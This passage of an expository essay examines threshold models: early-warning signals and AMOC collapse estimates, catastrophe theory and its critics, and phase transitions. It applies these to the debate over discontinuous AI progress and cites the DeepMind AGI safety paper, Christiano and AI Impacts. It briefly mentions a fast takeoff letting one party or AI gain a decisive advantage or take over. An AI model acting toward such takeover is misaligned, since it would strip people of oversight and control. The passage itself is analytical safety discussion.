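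Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare a mistake in interpreting warning signals to one made in a California criminal case. The prosecution had shown that a random innocent person would be very unlikely to match a description, and the lower courts treated this as proof that the person who did match was guilty. The corresponding mistake is to treat how often signals appear before known transitions as the chance that a bifurcation is near when a signal appears.

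Noise can push a system out of a stable state only through an unusual run of shocks in one direction. That run raises the measured variance even though the stability of the state has not changed. Records chosen because they end in a transition therefore show apparent warning signals. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to any large excursion, including one from which the system returns.

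A fair test must also include records without a transition, so that analysts can count false alarms as well as missed events. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) plots false alarms against missed events for every possible alarm level. It found that variance and similar summary statistics could be unreliable even when the data came from a system approaching a bifurcation of the assumed kind. Machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data, but researchers have scarcely tested it on real data, according to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025).

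Critical slowing down also gives no general warning of noise tipping or rate tipping because, as Ashwin and colleagues point out, neither requires any loss of stability. They make an exception for rate tipping under a steady drift, which becomes an ordinary bifurcation when the system is measured relative to the moving state, as with y above.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The most prominent use of these signals concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. A plausible feedback sustains the circulation, because it brings salty water north, which is dense and sinks, and the sinking keeps the current flowing. Enough fresh water from rain or melting ice could weaken the sinking, so that the current would bring less salt north. Many climate models show hysteresis when researchers slowly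 add fresh water to the North Atlantic.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated when the circulation would reach a fold. Continuous measurements of the current began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in, corrected for global warming. The variance and autocorrelation had both risen. They fitted a saddle-node equation with noise, assumed that its control parameter was approaching the fold at a constant rate, and obtained a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109 for reaching it. Their preprint had given 2034 to 2128, with a best estimate of 2057.

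Even if the model is right, the warning comes late. With the fitted values, the parameter takes 133 years to go from −2.7 to zero. A 50-year window can detect the higher variance only once the parameter passes about −1.2, roughly 59 years before the fold. Because the window is centred on that date, its data are not complete until 25 years later, about 34 years before the fold. About 20 years before the fold, the average wait for noise to tip the circulation drops below 50 years, and the circulation could collapse at any time.

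Researchers also dispute whether the rise in variance is real. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) examined an earlier claim by Niklas Boers, which was based on eight indirect measures of the circulation. Ocean measurements were very sparse before the 1950s, and one dataset fills the gaps with default values that do not fluctuate, so variance rises as real measurements replace them. Climate model output that had no warning signal showed one when it was sampled in the same uneven way. This criticism does not directly test the Ditlevsens' series, but that series also starts in 1870, so an analyst would need to show that it does not have the same fault.

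Another estimate appears to agree with theirs. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used a reconstruction of the ocean that combines measurements with a model, and obtained an average date of 2050, with a 10–90% range of 2037 to 2064. According to the paper, the agreement may be a coincidence, and the method gives only a lower bound on the date. Both estimates extrapolate a trend in statistical signals, so they share a source of error.

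Simulations show that a reliable warning of collapse may need centuries of data. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) used another model and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which stretch of the simulation they analysed. They proposed watching the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which is directly connected to the salt feedback. They conclude from reconstructions of the present ocean that the circulation is heading towards a tipping point.

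Work from 2025 and 2026 has widened the disagreement. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports declining stability in the eastern subpolar Atlantic in both observations and climate models. The models match the observed signal only under more warming than the Paris Agreement allows, which suggests that the models make the circulation too stable. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, simulated a collapse in which the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend since 1993, but this is weaker evidence than a sudden shift would be.

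Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, reversed the input instead of looking for warnings. They ran a climate model with very high emissions, with and without meltwater from Greenland. By 2300 the circulation had weakened to 7.5 sverdrups (million cubic metres of water per second) without the meltwater and 3.5 with it. With meltwater, the circulation declined in proportion to cumulative emissions, without a jump.

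In separate runs, carbon dioxide fell by 1% a year from 2250 until it returned to its 2015 level, and the extra meltwater stopped. The circulation recovered to about 20 sverdrups within 50 years of carbon dioxide levelling off, with or without the earlier meltwater. In an earlier comparison of eight climate models without meltwater, it recovered fully in seven.

These results are evidence against a collapse that would be irreversible for centuries, at least in the models. They do not contradict the hysteresis in freshwater experiments, because carbon dioxide is a different control parameter and affects the ocean in other ways. Mehling and colleagues could not exclude hysteresis over thousands of years, because their runs did not reach equilibrium. If real ocean currents are less stable than simulated ones, as the 2025 paper argues, recovery in models is only limited evidence that the real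 ones would recover.

Lohmann doubts that the statistical signals can settle the question. Greenhouse gases are changing faster than the deep ocean can adjust, so the clearest rise in variance may come after the fold. The total flow of the circulation seems the natural output to watch, but in several models it shows no warning before collapse. Sinking could also stop in only one region, and the signals might not distinguish this partial collapse from a complete one. Researchers need a detailed model of the system to interpret a signal, although early-warning methods were meant to work without one.

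The evidence gives much stronger support for concern about the circulation's stability than for any estimated tipping date. Each estimate relies on a short record and assumes both a fold bifurcation, which nobody has observed, and a linear approach to the threshold.

### Testing a system directly

Where an investigator can control the system, three experiments are more informative than waiting for slow fluctuations.

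One test for two stable states is to raise the input past the apparent threshold and lower it again, at two or more speeds. A loop at one speed is not enough to show two stable states, because any system that responds slowly will produce one. For example, dx/dt = h − x has a single stable state. If h changes at speed v, x lags behind by v, so the outputs on the way up and the way down differ by 2v. Halving the speed halves this gap. In the cubic system above, slowing the sweep narrows the loop only to 0.77, the distance between the folds, as long as noise is negligible. A further test is to change the strength of the feedback thought to create the loop. In *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*, strengthening this feedback made the loop larger.

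One test for two stable states is to hold the input fixed, push the output and watch whether it returns. In the cubic system at h = 0, x returns after a push from −1 to −0.1, but a push to 0.1 sends it to the other state. The smallest push that switches the system locates the unstable state, which passive records don't show. The size of that push also indicates how close the fold is, falling from 1.0 at h = 0 to 0.45 at h = 0.3. Smaller pushes show the recovery rate directly. Temporarily removing fish is a test of this kind in turbid lakes, and *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* describes how cutting the plants could switch a clear lake to the turbid state.

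**Two clusters of outcomes at one input suggest two stable states.** To look for them, an investigator can start many copies of the system from different states, hold the input constant and plot where they end up. Two clusters with few outcomes between them can also have other causes. A hidden second input, such as depth in a set of lakes, can separate systems that each have only one stable state. Clusters may also be temporary, as in the larger language models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, where some training runs made the jump later than others. The investigator should therefore run the copies for several times the slowest recovery time and check that the clusters remain. If they do, using a brief push to move one copy from each cluster into the other would show that the same system can rest in both states.

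## Justifying a threshold model: the rise and fall of catastrophe theory

Ecologists can remove fish from a lake and watch what happens, but no one can run a similar experiment on a prison riot or a stock-market crash. For systems like these, some researchers in the 1970s tried to justify threshold models with a general theorem. The French mathematician René Thom had classified the sudden changes that a broad class of systems can undergo. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman named the approach catastrophe theory and promoted it widely. A catastrophe in this sense is any sudden change, harmful or not.

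### What Thom proved

Suppose a system's state x always moves downhill on a curve V(x), called its potential, so that dx/dt = −dV/dx. The stable states are the bottoms of the curve's valleys. Changing a control parameter reshapes the curve, and if the valley that holds the system disappears, the state moves abruptly to another valley.

Thom classified the ways valleys and hilltops can merge in a smooth potential with at most four control parameters. *Catastrophe Theory* (Zeeman, 1976) lists the seven types. With one parameter, the only type is the fold, which is the saddle-node bifurcation described above. A second parameter adds the cusp, and a third and fourth add five more complicated types. With five parameters there are eleven types, and with more than five the number is generally infinite (Rosser, 2003, *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*).

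The list covers only generic changes, meaning those that keep their qualitative form when the potential changes slightly. The change in dx/dt = ax − x³ is not generic. As a rises through zero, the state x = 0 becomes unstable and two stable states branch off at ±√a, so the stable value of x has a kink at a = 0. Adding 0.01 to the right-hand side removes the kink. As a rises, x then moves smoothly onto the upper branch, and the lower branch appears separately, through a fold, at a = 0.088. The kink remains only if something such as an exact symmetry keeps the added constant at zero.

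The theorem also applies only near the point where steady states merge. For example, dx/dt = h + ax − x³ and dx/dt = h + ax − x³ + 0.1x⁵ have the same kind of cusp near x = 0. But when h and a are zero, x always returns to zero in the first system, while in the second it grows without bound if it starts above 3.2. The classification also allows any smooth change of coordinates, so the theorem doesn't identify which measured quantities correspond to h and a, or the measured values at which a jump will occur.

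### From a smooth response to a jump

The cusp is the first of those two equations,

dx/dt = h + ax − x³,

which reduces to the earlier hysteresis example when a = 1. At a steady state, h = x³ − ax. If a is negative, this rises steadily with x, so each h has one steady state and x responds smoothly. If a is positive, the same calculation as before puts the folds at x = ±√(a/3), and squaring the values of h there gives the fold lines,

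27h² = 4a³.

There are two stable states when 27h² is less than 4a³, and one when it is greater.

| a | x as h slowly rises | x as h slowly falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Smooth, slope 0.33 at h = 0 | Same path |
| −0.1 | Smooth, slope 10 at h = 0 | Same path |
| 0 | Continuous, infinite slope at h = 0 | Same path |
| 0.75 | Jumps from −0.5 to 1 at h = 0.25 | Jumps from 0.5 to −1 at h = −0.25 |
| 3 | Jumps from −1 to 2 at h = 2 | Jumps from 1 to −2 at h = −2 |

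Zeeman calls h the normal factor and a the splitting factor. Quadrupling a from 0.75 to 3 doubles the jump and makes the hysteresis loop eight times as wide. The system can also move from the upper state to the lower one without a jump if a falls below zero, h then changes, and a rises again.

### Zeeman's choice of axes

Zeeman demonstrated the cusp with a cardboard disc that turns on a pivot and has two rubber bands attached to its edge. One band is tied to a fixed point, and the experimenter moves the free end of the other. At certain positions of the free end, the disc suddenly swings round. When the experimenter retraces the path, the disc swings back at a different position. The potential here is the energy stored in the bands, so anyone can calculate the fold lines and compare them with the disc's behaviour.

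His model of aggression in dogs put rage and fear on the two control axes and behaviour, from retreat to attack, on a third axis. The evidence for the control axes came from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who had proposed that an open mouth indicates rage and flattened ears indicate fear. A dog that feels both strongly may attack or flee but is unlikely to stay neutral. In the model, an attacking dog that grows more afraid keeps attacking until it suddenly flees, and a frightened dog that grows angrier suddenly attacks.

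Zeeman claimed that from the two likely behaviours one could "deduce the shape of the entire surface", although the theorem is only local. He didn't say at what levels of rage and fear a dog would switch between attacking and fleeing. A dog could also have two likely behaviours without a cusp. If the chance of attack rose smoothly with rage minus fear, a dog with equal amounts of both would attack half the time and flee half the time, regardless of its earlier mood.

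In Zeeman's stock market model, the normal factor was excess demand for shares. He was less sure of the splitting factor, which he said "might be related" to the proportion of shares that speculators held. The output was the rate at which the price index rose or fell. When speculators held a large proportion of shares, a small drop in demand could cause a crash. The falling market would then discourage speculation, so the recovery would be smooth.

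Zeeman's model of disturbances at Gartree Prison in 1972 did use records. According to Rosser, Zeeman measured alienation as punishment plus segregation, and tension as sickness plus applications to the governor plus welfare visits. These sums are hard to justify because they count one sick prisoner the same as one welfare visit, and a different weighting would move the points relative to the fold lines. Staff may also punish and segregate prisoners because of a disturbance, in which case alienation, which the model treats as an input, partly measures the outcome.

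### The critique

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked applied catastrophe theory in *Nature* in 1977, and Gina Kolata reported on the dispute in *Science* the same year. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) examined a model of war by Zeeman and Carlos Isnard and concluded that its supposed explanation only restated the fact that discontinuities exist.

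The war model has threat and cost as its control axes. As Zeeman described it, a threatened nation may make concession after concession, but beyond some limit further threat leads to a sudden declaration of war. Without a scale for threat or a value for the limit, this fits almost any history, because we can only tell whether a nation has passed the limit by whether it has declared war.

A second objection was that few of the modelled systems had a known potential. With a single output, any smooth equation dx/dt = f(x) has a potential, minus the integral of f, so the requirement is weak. With two outputs, dx/dt = f and dy/dt = g derive from a potential only if y has the same effect on f as x has on g (∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x). Predator-prey models fail this test, because more predators slow the growth of prey while more prey speed the growth of predators. Yves Balasko, an economist who had used the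 theory himself, concluded that economic models rarely satisfy its conditions.

Rosser describes two mathematicians, John Guckenheimer and Vladimir Arnold, as more balanced critics. Guckenheimer pointed out in 1973 that time cannot be a control parameter in such a system, although many applications used it as one. Arnold stressed that many kinds of sudden change lie outside Thom's list and mocked the "mysticism" of Thom's philosophical claims.

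Zeeman had invited this criticism by writing that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". Noise tipping is a counterexample, because the system jumps while its stable state still exists. Zeeman acknowledged elsewhere in the article that mathematicians did not yet know the rules for jumps between repeating cycles.

### The defence and the uses that lasted

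Zeeman had already called his behavioural examples "a phenomenological model only" that could not yet explain the behaviour. He also listed five signs of a cusp: two modes of behaviour, sudden jumps, hysteresis, an inaccessible middle range, and divergence, where a small initial difference leads to very different outcomes. Zeeman expected an investigator who found one sign to look for the other four. This makes the model easier to test than the critics acknowledged, provided the investigator treats a missing sign as evidence against it.

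*In support of catastrophe theory* (Berry, 1977) was among the replies published in *Nature*. Thom answered the objection about time by treating the catastrophe as part of a larger system that includes time, though Rosser thinks it would be very hard to check in practice that this is legitimate. In 1983, Thom conceded that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded", but he continued to defend the theory as a way to understand and classify phenomena. Boutot (1993) took a similar position in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, admitting that the practical results were limited but defending the theory as a philosophy of nature.

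The theory fared better in physics, and Zahler and Sussmann accepted that it could work where a model follows from physical laws. One example is caustics, the bright curves that form when a curved surface focuses light, such as the cusp that sunlight forms on a cup of coffee. Light takes paths along which its travel time is stationary (usually a minimum), so optics supplies the function that the theorem needs. The control parameters are measurable coordinates in space. Thom showed that a stationary caustic can have only three kinds of singular point, a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

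Economists largely abandoned the theory, which Rosser considers an overreaction. He points out that Zahler and Sussmann called Zeeman's stock-market model unscientific because its trend-following traders lacked rational expectations. After the US market fell 22% on 19 October 1987, economists came to accept such traders, who are now common in financial models. This supports Zeeman's assumption about traders but not his cusp, which most of the newer models do not use. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* sets out a procedure for economists and finds that the theory has limited relevance to their models.

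### Fitting a cusp to data

Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, attributes many of the negative reactions to simplistic applications that nobody could test statistically. The statistician Loren Cobb had begun to address this in the late 1970s by adding random noise to the cusp equation. If h and a stay fixed long enough, and x is rescaled to absorb the strength of the noise, the probability density of x is proportional to

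exp(hx + ax²/2 − x⁴/4).

The peaks of this density are the stable states, and the trough between them is the unstable one. With h = 0, the peaks are only about 1.3 times as high as the trough when a = 1, but about 9.5 times as high when a = 3. Near the tip of the cusp, where a is small, a small sample could therefore fail to show two clusters.

*Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R* (Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2009) provides software for Cobb's method, which treats h and a as weighted sums of measured variables and finds the weights that make the data most probable. Cobb required the cusp to fit significantly better than linear regression and at least 10% of observations to lie between the fold lines. A later, stricter test compares the cusp with a logistic curve, which can be as steep as needed to fit the data but has no folds.

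In one example, 1,387 Dutch people answered on a five-point scale whether the government should force companies to share profits equally with workers. Political orientation and involvement determine the normal factor, and involvement alone determines the splitting factor.

| Model | BIC (lower is better) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4,018.5 | 0.13 |
| Logistic curve | 3,985.9 | 0.16 |
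| Cusp | 3,660.4 | −0.10 |

The cusp model has a much better BIC than the logistic curve. Grasman and colleagues explain that its negative share of explained variance is possible because the fitted densities are skewed, and they advise ignoring that measure. However, only 52 of the 1,387 people, or 3.7%, lie between the fold lines, well below Cobb's 10%. Much of the cusp's advantage therefore probably comes from people for whom it predicts a single skewed peak. They fitted the logistic curve by least squares, which suits symmetric errors, so the comparison tests the shape of the scatter as well as the presence of folds. A logistic curve with skewed errors would make the comparison fairer. The survey also recorded each person's view only once, so it can't show whether anyone's attitude jumps or has hysteresis.

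On 50 artificial cases generated from a cusp, the method favoured the cusp over the logistic curve, with a BIC of 116.9 against 126.6. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, that gap implies odds of about 125 to 1 for the cusp.

Some applications have used real economic data. Rosser describes a study by Fischer and Jammernegg, who applied Cobb's density to US inflation from 1957 to 1983. They placed the cusp point at about 7% for both unemployment and expected inflation, with a jump upwards in 1973–74 and another at the end of 1977. Rosser calls their model ad hoc. *Realizing stock market crashes* (2013) applies the logistic comparison to share returns and allows volatility to change over time.

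*A Novel Nonlinear Fertility Catastrophe Model Based on Thom's Differential Equations* (2025) uses a weaker test. It treats a positive splitting factor as related to catastrophic events, and statistically significant normal and splitting factors as evidence that they occur. But when a = 1 and h = 0.5, the splitting factor is positive and there is still only one stable state, because 27h² (6.75) exceeds 4a³ (4). A significant normal factor may mean no more than a significant slope in an ordinary regression.

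Psychologists have proposed that depression can arise from symptoms that activate one another. *Major depression as a complex dynamic system* (2016) simulated such symptoms and used the cusp software to test whether stress acts as the normal factor and the strength of the connections as the splitting factor. Because the data were simulated, the test examined the model's mathematics and not whether it describes patients accurately. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) links the cusp to a network in which every element influences every other, but reports that difficulty fitting and comparing models has limited its practical use.

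### A checklist for threshold models

The same four checks apply to any threshold model, whether or not it uses a cusp. Zeeman's model of territorial fish on coral reefs is a convenient example because its control parameters, the size of an invading fish and the distance from the nest, are easy to measure. A fish fleeing home turns to fight when it crosses one perimeter, and a fish chasing an invader away gives up at another. The model predicts that the first perimeter is smaller than the second, and that both shrink as the invader gets larger.

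1. **Measure the axes independently of the outcome.** A researcher can measure the invader's length and its distance from the nest without knowing whether the resident attacks. If an axis combines several measurements, the researcher should fix the weights before seeing the outcomes and check whether other reasonable weights give the same result.
2. **Derive the mechanism.** The cusp describes two stable behaviours at one distance but does not explain them. An explanation might be that fighting raises a hormone that makes further fighting more likely. The researcher could then block the hormone and see whether the gap between the perimeters closes.
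3. **Fit a smooth rival.** In the simplest one, the chance of attack falls smoothly with distance and does not depend on what the fish was doing before. Both models need equally flexible errors, and the researcher should compare them on fish left out of the fit.
4. **State a prediction that could fail.** The smooth rival gives equal perimeters, while the cusp might give 1.5 metres on the way home and 2.5 metres on the way out (invented figures). The cusp model is wrong for these fish if the gap shrinks towards zero when they move more slowly, as a gap caused by a mere lag would.

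## Telling phase transitions that jump from those that do not

Zeeman had to assume the potential behind his models, but for a magnet or a pan of water, physicists can calculate a similar curve from the behaviour of the atoms or molecules. The curve's shape determines whether the output jumps or only bends.

### Where the free energy stops being smooth

The curve is the free energy, F. Take the sum that Kadanoff uses for the Ising model, which adds exp(−H(c)/T) over every arrangement c, and call it Z. Then

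F = −T ln Z.

The free energy F equals the average energy minus the temperature T times the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements the system spreads over. Many measurable quantities are derivatives of F. In a magnet, as *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) explains, the magnetisation is (up to a sign) the first derivative with respect to the applied field. The second derivative gives the susceptibility, or how strongly the magnetisation responds to a small change in field.

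A phase transition is a point where the free energy per particle stops being smooth in the limit of infinitely many particles. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, calls a transition first-order if the free energy is continuous but has no first derivative there, and second-order if the first derivative exists but the second does not. Kadanoff explains that physicists once numbered higher orders too, but found too many kinds of continuous transition for the scheme to work. They now use two classes, first-order and continuous.

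No finite system has such a point, but Hohm considers the difference unimportant in practice for a bucket of freezing water, which has about 10²⁵ molecules. Physicists were slow to agree on whether Z could explain a sharp transition. The audience at a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals was so divided that the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

### One magnet that can bend or jump

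The mean-field magnet is a simple model with both kinds of transition. Each spin feels the external field h plus the average magnetisation m of all the other spins. A single spin in a field b has an average value of tanh(b/T), so m must satisfy

m = tanh((m + h)/T).

In these units, the coupling between spins has strength 1. Replacing a spin's neighbours with an average works well when each spin interacts with many others. It fails for a chain in which each spin has two neighbours. The equation predicts a transition at T = 1, but Ising solved the chain exactly and found none.

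Start by cooling the magnet with h = 0. The value m = 0 always satisfies the equation. For small m, tanh(m/T) is about m/T − m³/(3T³), so any other solution must have

m² ≈ 3T²(1 − T),

which is possible only below T = 1. As T falls, m grows continuously from zero, reaching 0.17 at T = 0.99, 0.53 at 0.90 and 0.71 at 0.80. This is a continuous transition, but an abrupt one, since 1% of cooling produces a sixth of the full magnetisation. An experimenter who took readings 1% apart could mistake it for a jump. A reading at T = 0.999 would give 0.05 and show that m shrinks towards zero.

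Now hold T fixed and raise h through zero, letting the magnet reach its lowest free energy at each step.

| h | m at T = 1.2 | m at T = 1.0 | m at T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.38 | −0.61 | −0.82 |
| −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

As h changes sign, m passes smoothly through zero at T = 1.2 but jumps from −0.71 to 0.71 at T = 0.8. This jump is a first-order transition. It shrinks from 1.4 at T = 0.8 to 1.1 at 0.9 and 0.3 at 0.99, and vanishes at T = 1.

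A third path avoids the transition. It starts at T = 0.8 and h = −0.1, warms the magnet to T = 1.2, raises h to 0.1 and cools the magnet back to T = 0.8. The magnetisation goes from −0.82 to −0.38, then to 0.38 and 0.82, with no jump or kink. Water can likewise change between liquid and steam without boiling, because the two are no longer distinct above about 374°C and 218 times atmospheric pressure.

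### Why a jump can come late and take time

The table assumes that the magnet is always at its lowest free energy. At T = 0.8 and h = 0.03, this minimum is at m = 0.75, but the free energy also has a shallower valley at m = −0.65. A magnet in the shallower valley is metastable. It stays there until noise pushes it over the hill between the valleys or until the valley disappears at h = 0.062, and this delay produces hysteresis.

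The wait can be extremely long. In the mean-field magnet, the hill's height is proportional to the number of spins N, and at h = 0.03 the average wait grows roughly as exp(0.0131N). That factor is about 4 for a hundred spins and half a million for a thousand.

In most materials, the particles interact mainly with their neighbours, so the new phase can start in one small region. This is nucleation. A droplet of the new phase with radius r gains free energy g per unit of volume but costs γ per unit of surface area, so forming it changes the free energy by

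4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g.

The free energy needed to form a droplet of radius r rises to a maximum of 16πγ³/(3g²) at r = 2γ/g, where γ is the surface energy per unit area and g is the free energy released per unit volume. This maximum is the barrier to the transition. Smaller droplets tend to shrink and larger ones to grow. For water below its freezing point, g is roughly proportional to the number of degrees below, so doubling that number cuts the barrier to about a quarter. With typical values for ice, the barrier is about 1,000 times the thermal energy of a molecule at −10°C and about 70 times at −40°C. Very pure water can therefore remain liquid far below 0°C. Dust or an ice crystal lowers the barrier, so the temperature at which a particular sample freezes depends on its impurities.

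Once freezing starts, latent heat slows it down. At a first-order transition driven by temperature, the entropy jumps by ΔS, and the system must absorb or release heat equal to TΔS. For ice this is 334 joules per gram, enough to warm the same mass of water from 0°C to 80°C. When water at −10°C begins to freeze, the heat it releases brings the mixture back to 0°C after only about an eighth has turned to ice. The rest freezes only as fast as the surroundings carry heat away.

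Melting is slow for the same reason. A 100-watt heater takes 56 minutes to melt a kilogram of ice at 0°C, and the temperature stays constant throughout. The melted share jumps when plotted against temperature but rises in a straight line when plotted against the heat supplied. Heat is not a rescaling of temperature, because a range of heat inputs corresponds to the single temperature of 0°C, so this is consistent with the earlier rule that a jump remains when the axis is rescaled.

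### From phase transition to capability leap

People sometimes argue that AI capability may leap because learning systems undergo phase transitions and phase transitions are abrupt. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that probably no mechanical brain would be "really useful until it is somewhere near to the critical size", and he expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having many. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) quote him in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, when discussing whether AI progress could accelerate. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.

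Many phase transitions are continuous, so the inference can fail at its first step. Calling a capability "emergent" does not show that it jumps, either. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, notes that nobody has established whether a discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for an emergent property. If a capability behaved like the cooling magnet, it would be weak just past the critical point, though perhaps only over a narrow range.

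Even a first-order transition doesn't have to produce a jump in the quantity that matters. At h = 0, the mean-field magnet has an energy of −m²/2 per spin. When m flips from −0.71 to 0.71, the energy is −0.25 both before and after, so someone who measured only energy would see a kink. Similarly, a jump in some internal variable of a neural network doesn't have to cause a jump in the share of useful work it can complete. Shah and colleagues argue that when one narrow capability improves suddenly, other capabilities probably become the bottleneck in real tasks.

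How long a transition takes depends on how fast the input changes. Suppose a capability appears over a doubling of training compute. If compute grows steadily, tripling every year, the transition takes about seven and a half months. But if each new model uses ten times the compute of the last, the whole rise may fall between two models. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a score going from chance to above 90% in a single scaling step. The two they describe are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen because it misleads language models. Both steps increased compute roughly tenfold or more, so neither shows how narrow the transition was.

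Developers can also go around a transition, as on the magnet's third path, because they change training data, model design and prompting as well as compute. A related case is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning and helps only above a certain scale. Shah and colleagues point out that this threshold is where the new method overtakes the old one. Suppose both methods score 40% at that scale, and each doubling of compute adds 2 points with the old method and 10 with the new one. A developer who always uses the better method sees the gain per doubling rise from 2 points to 10 at the threshold, but the score itself does not jump.

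Metastability gives some support to the other side. A capability could lie unused in existing models until someone found a technique that brought it out, much as supercooled water stays liquid until a crystal forms. Shah and colleagues worry that outsiders might discover a technique that works through ordinary access to a model, which would give many users capabilities that had not passed safety testing. The comparison with water is loose, but the risk does not depend on it, because discovering a technique can itself be a sudden change in the input.

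### The argument over discontinuous AI progress

In February 2018, AI Impacts and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published influential cases against a leap in AI progress within a day of each other. AI Impacts' case, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, surveys the arguments for a jump. The question matters because, according to AI Impacts, a large discontinuity would make it more likely that one party could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, AI Impacts accepts that AI could take over the world without a step change, but considers this less likely.

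*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version. We should therefore expect someone to build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would already transform the world almost as much. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

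The weak step in Christiano's argument is the inference that a slightly worse design will have a slightly smaller effect. In the magnet at T = 0.8, settings of h = −0.01 and h = 0.01 are almost identical but produce opposite magnetisations. His conclusion therefore needs evidence that an AI system's effect varies smoothly with its quality, not just the existence of earlier and worse systems.

AI Impacts considers an argument of this kind, which it calls payoff thresholds. For example, gradual improvements in boats could suddenly make it possible to reach the next island. It replies that people work harder to cross a threshold when they expect a large reward. If a gun that fired projectiles at just over 500 metres per second were a hundred times as useful as one just under, manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to build it. Projectile speed might jump, but the guns' value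 for money would not. AI Impacts offers nuclear weapons as a possible example, because explosive power per unit of mass jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump.

That reply assumes the manufacturers know where the threshold is. Nobody would make extra effort to reach a threshold they did not expect, so its benefits could arrive without that effort to offset them. AI Impacts itself calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

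Another argument for a jump is that humans are far more successful than other hominids in many ways, despite the small evolutionary distance between them. AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful abilities. It also doubts that matching humans is a single threshold, because people differ in skill and a machine's advantage differs by task. It finds none of the arguments convincing but calls the matter "an open question".

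Shah and colleagues base DeepMind's safety plans on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort. The plans can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, frequent or general. Their evidence includes one study that predicted average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute of the model it was predicting. Another study predicted broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute, but with errors of up to 20 points, which leaves room for a sizeable jump.

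They consider most proposed sources of a future jump unlikely and find threshold effects the most compelling. Reasoning might become coherent enough at some level to unlock many capabilities at once. They still expect the impact to be "minimal", because other fields also have thresholds but rarely see discontinuous progress.

This conclusion depends on how independently capabilities improve. Shah and colleagues argue that progress in a heavily researched field is the sum of many smaller, at least partly uncorrelated advances, so a jump in one hardly moves the total. In the magnet at T = 0.8, changing h from −0.01 to 0.01 shifts the average of uncoupled spins by only 0.025, but that of coupled spins by about 1.5. If many capabilities relied on a single ingredient, such as coherent reasoning, they could change together like the coupled spins.

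Benchmark results suggest that capabilities are correlated but have so far improved smoothly. The capability score that Ruan and colleagues calculated for 77 language models captured most of the differences between them and rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. This is evidence against a general jump within the range those models covered, but weaker evidence against a threshold beyond it, since a magnet at T = 1.2 shows no jump either.

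A later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that there is "no clear capability threshold that has particular significance" and that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world. Its claim is about effects as well as abilities, so it could be right even if some capability did jump.

Much of the disagreement also comes from confusing discontinuous progress with fast progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to separate the two. Shah and colleagues place no limit on progress per year. They think AI that automates AI research could cause a large jump in capabilities relative to time, while capabilities remained continuous relative to a rapidly growing research effort. A government that plans by calendar date would then face a sudden change, even if approximate continuity held.

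## Finding sharp thresholds in percolation and random graphs

The transitions of magnets and water depend on energy and temperature, but randomness alone can also produce a transition. Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley showed this in 1957 with percolation, a model of fluid seeping through a porous solid. Each channel in a lattice is open with probability p, independently of the others. On an infinite square lattice, the probability that the open channels form an infinite cluster is 0 if p is ½ or less and 1 if p is greater. However, the share of the lattice that the cluster occupies grows continuously from zero as p rises above ½.

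### The giant component

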